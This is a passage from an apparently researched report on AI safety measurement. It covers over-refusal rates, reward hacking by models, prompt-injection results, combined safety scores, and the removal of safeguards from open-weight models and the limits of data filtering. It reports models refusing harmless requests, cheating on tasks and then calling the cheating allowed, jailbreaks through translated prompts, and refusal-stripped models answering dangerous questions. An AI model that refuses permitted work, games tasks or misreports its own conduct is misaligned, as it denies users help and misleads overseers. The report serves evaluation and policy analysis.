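### What over-refusal costs

The same study found many refusals of harmless requests. Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology because a filter against biological weapons blocked the request. Several larger models refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word describes a normal feature. Smaller models correctly treated this request as harmless.

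Such refusals slow down students and programmers. They can also drive legitimate users towards models with fewer safeguards, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in.

Even so, some false refusals are justified. A developer can reasonably block many harmless biology questions if this stops one person from making a weapon, but blocking many harmless jokes to stop one offensive joke would make little sense. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's test could be a sensible precaution or a nuisance, depending on how many defenders need that kind of help and whether they can get it another way.

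Over-refusal can also depend on the language of the request. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and again in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

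The sentences were harmless, so GPT-5.2 made fewer unnecessary refusals in Swahili. But the result suggests that its refusals depend more on English words than on meaning, which would be dangerous if the same were true of harmful requests. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which translating harmful requests into less widely used languages got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time.

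On sentences about race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2's completions contained stereotypes 39.2% of the time in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Refusals may explain part of that gap, since a sentence the model refuses to complete can't contain a stereotype. Google Translate produced the Swahili prompts, and native speakers found errors in them, so some of the differences may be due to poor translation.

### Cheating on permitted tasks

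A model that refuses every dangerous request can still break the rules of a task it accepts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports most of the Gray Swan rates below, and the tracker itself lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The second column comes from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The third shows cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

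| Developer | Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | CheatBench | AISI, 475 runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% | – | GPT-5.4 14.1%; GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 11% | Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 75% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | Grok 78% | – |

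Google's two models in the Gray Swan test are further apart (54.8 percentage points) than GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 (50.1 points), so a buyer who knows only that a model comes from Google knows little about how often it will cheat. Al Hasan and Biswas found steady behaviour within model families, but they studied refusals in older models, and Google's two models belong to different generations. Training may have changed between them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's finding that training techniques, not just raw ability, substantially affect how much a model cheats.

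The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios and 11% in CheatBench. It was the most honest model in CheatBench. Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, so any OpenAI model tested there must have cheated at least that often. But an OpenAI model did best in Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have used different OpenAI models, and they count different shortcuts in different tasks.

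Each AISI rate, based on 475 runs, has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small gaps, such as those between the three OpenAI models, may be due to chance. Instructions can matter too. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple ones such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed.

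Google's models did much better on another part of Gray Swan's tracker, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, the two lowest rates. Open-weight models had the highest rates, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%.

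Gray Swan published a very poor result for an Nvidia model even though Nvidia had helped it develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks. Models with open weights don't always do badly. In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly known attacks of this kind hijacked GLM-5.2, but it held out less well than American closed models against attacks that CAISI developed automatically.

### Why the scores can't be averaged

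Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to combine tests like these into one safety score in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The researchers reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a realistic work setting, with background documents and some pressure to comply. They scored 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

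The table shows nine of the models. The average gives equal weight to the reworded items and the work settings, while the worst case counts only a model's lowest score on each item.

| Model | Reworded | Work setting | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 65.9 |
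| GLM-5.2 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 58.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.2 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 have the same average score, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 14 points. GLM-5.2 does better than Grok 4.5 on average but worse in the worst case. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved more safely in the realistic setting, while DeepSeek behaved much less safely, so a test that used only direct requests would have understated the gap between DeepSeek and the other two.

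GLM-5.2 also scored higher than Google's closed Gemini 3.6 Flash, although it had refused nothing in SaferAI's test. Both results can be right because the index includes manipulation and loss of control, while SaferAI tested only cyber and biology tasks.

A worst-case score is more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one version of a request to work. But the score is lower partly because each item gives the model several chances to fail. If a model responds safely 90% of the time and has five independent chances to fail on each item, it passes all five only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, of the time. The same model would score lower on a test with more variations.

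The index has other weaknesses. A human reviewer judged that about a sixth of a sample of rewritten items no longer tested the same harm, and the share was a third for manipulation items. The AI graders came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best results, although in a small sample these graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. One AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses.

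Results from different groups would be even harder to combine because the groups measure safeguards differently. On standard benchmarks, *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, gave GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59% and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%. With prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the worst-case safe rate fell below 6%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates the dollar cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. That cost varied more than a hundredfold among four closed models under identical conditions, although the figures apply only to attackers using FAR.AI's tools.

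A cheating rate, a refusal rate and the price of a jailbreak have no natural common scale. Averaging them would also let good results in one area hide a serious failure in another. For example, a model that behaved perfectly in nine areas but helped everyone who asked for a biological weapon would average 90% across all ten.

A combined score also has to decide whether a more capable model should count as more dangerous. Emmerson and colleagues let readers choose, using the formula

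score = s<sup>1 − w</sup> × (100 − c)<sup>w</sup>,

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of general ability and w is the weight the reader gives to ability. Suppose model A has a safety score of 85 and an ability of 60, and model B has 70 and 20. If w is 0, A wins by 85 to 70. If w is 0.5, B wins by about 75 to 58. Testing can improve the estimates of s and c, but the choice of w depends on how much risk a reader thinks ability adds when a model usually behaves well.

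## Which safeguards survive when model weights are released

Most tests of deployed models measure them as their developers or hosts run them. Those results are less informative for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove the protections the developer added after training. A developer planning an open release therefore has to ask which safeguards will still work on a copy it doesn't control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed what researchers know about this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

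### What travels with the weights

| Safeguard | What happens to it on a private copy |
|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | They disappear, because nobody needs an account to run a downloaded model |
| Filters on requests and answers | They become optional, even if the developer publishes them with the model |
| Monitoring | It disappears, so nobody can notice a pattern across conversations |
| Refusal training | It travels with the weights, but the user can remove it |
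| Missing knowledge | It travels with the weights and takes more effort to undo, but the user can supply the information in a prompt |
| Fixes and recall | The developer can publish a better version but can't replace or withdraw existing copies |
| Licence terms | They still apply on paper, but the developer can rarely enforce them |

Developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn the copies already downloaded of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

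Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released separate filter models that a business can run next to an open-weight model. These filters help hosts that want protection but lack the staff to build it, though they do nothing about a user who doesn't want to be filtered.

Licences can also fail to prevent misuse once weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military projects although the licence prohibited military use. It also describes research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while retraining it for a harmless purpose. Standard tests often miss such changes.

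Many people remove safeguards on purpose. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to have no safeguards. That number doesn't measure harm, since many of these users may just have been tired of needless refusals. The harm is clearer for images, where altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

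### How developers filter training data

Missing knowledge has the best chance of surviving an open release. A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers have found it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it, so some developers try to keep dangerous material out from the start. A typical filter works like this:

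1. The developer decides, ideally with specialists, which subjects the model should not learn.
2. A cheap program scans every document for terms that suggest those subjects. Most documents contain none and go straight into the training data.
3. A classifier, usually a small AI model, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.
4. The developer trains the new model on what is left and, ideally, filters the material for later training phases too.
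5. Testers check whether the model lacks the knowledge, whether it has become worse at anything else, and how much retraining would restore what is missing.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 10,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones. If it screened every document, it would miss 500 dangerous ones and discard about a million harmless ones.

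Suppose the scan for terms first narrows the documents to 5 million, including 9,800 of the dangerous ones. With the same error rates, the classifier would discard only about 50,000 harmless documents, but 690 dangerous ones would reach the model. In practice the classifier's error rate would probably be higher, because the harmless documents the scan passes to it look more suspicious than average.

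Whether 690 is too many depends on how much text a model needs to learn a subject. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and then have to start again.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on subjects related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It removed many harmless documents, but the researchers observed no loss in the models' ability in unrelated subjects.

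When researchers tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Each step is one small update to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that protections added after training resist several hundred steps at most when people other than their inventors test them. Inventors often report much better results for their own methods.

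This was a large improvement, but it may not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable text could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker.

Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, for example as a textbook or scientific paper, because the models could use it to answer questions. A model with web search might find such material itself. An additional method applied after training helped with this problem in the unaltered model, but it did not withstand tampering.

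A filtered model might still be less useful to an attacker than one that already knows the subject. Human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Large models can learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering.

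Results from other projects are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. In the studies they reviewed, filtering worked best when it removed a whole field of science or engineering, and did little against narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as producing toxic language. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't. Casper and O'Brien both worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their fairly favourable view of filtering is not independent of that work.

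### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a harder subject. During development, the company noticed that material about cyberattacks and tasks in finding software flaws had got into mid-training, which comes after most of pretraining, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both phases but kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

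Moonshot then measured how well the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5% (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

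Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model, which Moonshot released, was still far stronger at hacking than K3. It kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or about five-sixths.

One likely reason is that Moonshot AI filtered late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, never saw the documents that were filtered out. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much retraining it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points, which matters most once the weights are public.

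The model was still very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It might have scored higher without the filtering, but the loss can't have been crippling.

Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November and said it aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a form of the marginal risk argument, so the limit rises whenever another developer's model gets better at hacking. Even so, Moonshot gave up some ability before an open release and published how much it gave up. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called that account frank and unusual for a model launch.

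### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Much of the knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon is specialised, so a model with very little information about dangerous viruses can still write good software or summarise a contract. Many of the details also come from laboratory work, so a model that lacks them can't easily work them out from general principles.

Hacking relies much more on ordinary programming. Finding a security flaw requires reading code and spotting where it might do something its author didn't intend, as a good code reviewer does. Turning the flaw into an attack takes a lot of debugging. A developer that removes only documents about hacking leaves most of these skills in place, and it can't remove the skills themselves without making the model bad at programming. Software also gives quick feedback, so a model that lacks a technique can try many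 variations until one works.

Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so filtering also makes a model less useful for defence. Moonshot argued that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely tied to beneficial ones.

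Biology has some of this overlap too, since a vaccine researcher may need exactly the material that a filter removes. The researcher could add the relevant papers to the prompt, but so could an attacker who can find and recognise them.

### How developers test open models before release

Testing a model only as released will understate the risk if users can change it. In an early attempt to address this, OpenAI tested retrained copies of gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the copies did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both biology and hacking.

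METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined the method and sent OpenAI recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and, in METR's judgment, at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One urgent recommendation was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. Scores had passed the baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so METR thought the final rating could depend heavily on it. The review improved the test, but OpenAI decided which advice to follow.

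Few developers did anything similar. Casper and colleagues looked at ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation, and counted which safeguards the developers described in their technical reports:

| Safeguard or test | Families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
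| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies after release | 0 of 10 |

Some of the six devoted only a sentence or two to data filtering. Developers may also use safeguards they don't describe, so these numbers measure what developers disclose better than what they do. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) also listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for open releases by Google, Meta and xAI.

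*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues), published by RAND in May 2026, proposed four evaluation methods that account for the particular risks of open weights. Of the 37 model families it reviewed, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, one had been evaluated with all four methods and most with none.

The developers released those models before RAND published the proposal, so they could not have designed their tests around it. But the idea that testers should account for tampering was already well known, and OpenAI had shown in August 2025 that a developer could do it. Casper also worked on both reviews, so the agreement between them is less striking than it would be if unconnected teams had written them.

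Governments can also test open models before release. On 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American AI institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One test measured how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Such testing can warn defenders, even if it doesn't delay the release. The US government also has a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

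### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues divide the unsolved technical problems into five groups, which follow a model from its training data to its use after release.

| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | For which kinds of harm filtering works; how to filter across many languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
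| Training methods | How to make a model forget something for good; how to change its beliefs without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Testing | How to build rigorous shared tests; which modifications to include in a worst-case estimate; how to choose the most informative attacks and defences to test; how to test thousands of models affordably |
| Release | How to protect the hidden part of a partly released model; how to make such a model fast enough to compete; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
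| After release | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

Training methods have been particularly disappointing. Researchers have tried many ways to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge or resist retraining, but other teams have usually defeated these methods quickly. The methods that hold up better tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest applying them for longer or during pretraining, but concede that methods applied after training may never completely remove some knowledge.

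Another idea is to teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that it gives wrong answers to anyone who asks. So far, researchers have struggled to do this for many facts at once or without affecting what the model has learned about related topics.

The testing problems affect all the others. Researchers measure an attack in steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and a defence that looks strong on one measure or against one kind of tampering may look weak on another measure or fail against another kind. A developer could therefore choose the test that makes its model look safest. A common test would help, but it would need to cover enough kinds of tampering that superficial protection would be unlikely to pass.

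Tracing copies of a released model could help investigators find out which model someone used and who had changed it, and help researchers learn how far a dangerous version has spread. It wouldn't directly prevent misuse. Current marks for identifying models often become undetectable after common modifications. Checking every pair of models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day.

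These problems get less attention than they deserve, partly because companies gain little from solving them and know that enough effort will eventually defeat any protection.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay releasing the weights and first watch how people use the model. Account checks, filters and monitoring all work during that period, and the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

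Moonshot's October launch followed this pattern, whatever the company's reasons. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious problem but probably not a subtle one. In a 2024 report on open weights, the US telecommunications agency NTIA quoted an estimate that substantial research on a model's effects on society takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

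*Beyond the Binary* proposes a more permanent version, in which access depends on risk. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Other users could run experiments on it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to release in any of these ways.

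Özcan and colleagues compare the restricted downloads to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share genetic and health data with approved researchers. The comparison works well for deciding who should get access, but the consequences of a leak differ. Leaked health records harm the people in them, while a single leaked copy of a model makes the model available to everyone.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If 200 research groups receive the weights and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or 63%. Sandboxes avoid most of this risk, but they prevent some research that requires the weights themselves. They also cost money to run, and Özcan and colleagues argue that developers committed to openness should be prepared to pay.

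Technical compromises between a closed and an open release are not yet practical for large models. A developer can publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. A developer can also publish the model in encrypted form, so that users need the developer's cooperation to run it. Existing methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

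Staged release also requires someone to set the threshold for each stage. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop these thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and to coordinate them internationally because people can download weights anywhere. They point out that experts can disagree even within one field. In 2025 the US National Academies and RAND both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but RAND considered the danger much more urgent. The National Academies had mainly studied specialised biological design tools, while RAND had focused on general-purpose language models.

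Critics of tighter release rules can reasonably object that a wrong threshold would cut off researchers who have no other access to advanced models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A threshold would also achieve little if only some developers followed it. Özcan and colleagues note that in mid-2025, Anthropic was warning that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which was free to download, had higher combined scores for general ability.

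## How soon open models match closed ones, and who then controls them

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed-weight model and later in an open-weight one, where people can get around the developer's protections. This delay is called the capability lag. Most estimates from 2026 put it at three to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how analysts measure it.

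### How to measure the lag

In the simplest method, an analyst takes an open-weight model released on date D, finds the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least as well, and subtracts:

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this with the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. That doesn't mean GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the best closed model of June, because Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

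Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag daily. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. A daily average tends to be longer than one measured only when open models are released, because the lag grows each day until a better open model comes out.

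The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the estimates. Simply requiring a higher score would have raised the average lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Kimi had not caught up under the stricter rule, but it may have under Epoch's, since the margins of error overlap heavily. Epoch's rule seems safer for planning against misuse because it is less likely to underestimate what an open model can do.

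### Why the estimates disagree

In spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch found for much the same period. One likely reason is that some of CAISI's tests are private, while developers can tune their models to do well on public ones.

In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public test than on a private one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. The two tests involve different tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. But *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by roughly 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

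Epoch gives this as one reason its figure may be too low. Another is that closed developers don't always release their best models, so open models are further behind the companies' internal models than behind the ones they sell.

The lag also varies by subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old closed model overall but a four-month-old one in cyber tasks. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The British institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The measured lag had been six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

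How Kimi K3 compares with Claude Fable 5 depends on the test. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end coding in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On professional tasks graded by experts, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report. That gap means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. In September, Mozilla put the lag at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3. The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind.

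| Source and date (2026) | Open models measured | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best available each day | General ability | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Leading open-weight models | General ability | Just over 4 months |
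| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | General ability | About 3 months; about 6 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend because almost every row uses a different method or model. AISI's comparison with its own 2025 tests is better evidence that the cyber lag shrank up to mid-2026. The lag may have grown again since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

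Benchmarks can also make a model look more useful than it is. The gap between open and closed models in *How far behind are open models?* was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

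### What a threshold achieves at different lags

Suppose a closed model crosses a capability threshold on 1 January and its developer adds strong filters. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model with the same ability arrives around 1 May. The filters limit who can use the ability until then, but afterwards they mainly stop people who don't look for another model.

The value of those four months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose defenders get access to the closed model on 1 January and fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After a lag of L months, the share still vulnerable is

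0.5<sup>L/3</sup>.

| Lag | The filters limit access until about | Systems still vulnerable by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 March | 63% |
| 4 months | 1 May | 40% |
| 8 months | 1 September | 16% |
| 12 months | 1 January of the next year | 6% |

If open models match closed ones after two months, most systems are still vulnerable when attackers get an unfiltered model. A strict threshold for adding filters then delays misuse only briefly while subjecting legitimate users to false refusals, and the developer might achieve more by warning software makers early. If the lag is twelve months, filters delay misuse long enough for defenders to finish most of the repairs. A developer whose looser threshold lets it release the model without filters gives attackers the ability a year earlier.

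Filters on closed models are still useful when the lag is short, because closed models keep improving. If an ability that closed models gained in January becomes freely available in May, the filters still cover the abilities closed models have gained since. Under the marginal risk argument, the developer could drop its protection for the older ability and concentrate on the newer ones.

Open models also catch up gradually. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did better than GLM-5.2 at turning known flaws into attacks, according to NIST. But it did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

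A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a patient attacker, since ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, failed attempts could alert defenders, which the simulation did not include. Open models may also lag behind closed ones for longer in biology, where filtering training data works better than it does for hacking.

AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders, and there are signs that defenders are using it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos, which suggests that AI is finding them at scale. But users aren't protected until they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, researchers showed GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working one-click attacks. It did this for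 six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers may therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, as well as find more flaws.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That is a good reason to start repairs now, though a few extra months would still let defenders finish more of them. In biology, even twelve months may be too short, because developing a vaccine or a new system for detecting disease usually takes longer than patching software.

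### Copies, altered versions and hosts

Once a developer publishes weights, copies can spread around the world within minutes. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Technically, with 153.6 million in February alone. Downloads don't show how many users a model has, since one company may fetch the same files many times. About 70% of the new models that developers built from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 started from Qwen, which is a better sign of its influence.

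Some of these derivatives are "abliterated", meaning their refusals have been removed. CBS News reports that a search for that word on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, the technology ethicist Catherine Flick told Tom's Hardware, and nobody may have checked whether its new answers are accurate. According to MacCarthy, when a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked one such model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, it answered. The answer may not have been a working method, but the model no longer had the refusals meant to stop it from giving one.

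The largest open models are too big for most people to run, so most users rely on a company that hosts them. Serving Kimi K3, for example, takes at least eight machines with eight specialised chips each, according to the Mozilla report. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks all host open-weight models, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Low prices help customers but leave a host little money for monitoring that its rivals don't provide.

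Companies that host open models can still apply account checks and filters. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, an ability might first appear in a closed model, reach large open models about four months later, and be available on a home computer within a year of its first appearance. Until it reaches home computers, responsible hosts could make misuse harder for people without their own servers. But a well-funded group could rent chips and run the weights itself, or find a careless host abroad.

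Price helps explain why open models spread so quickly. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Mozilla's first *State of Open Source AI* report estimated that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue.

### Companies that run open models themselves

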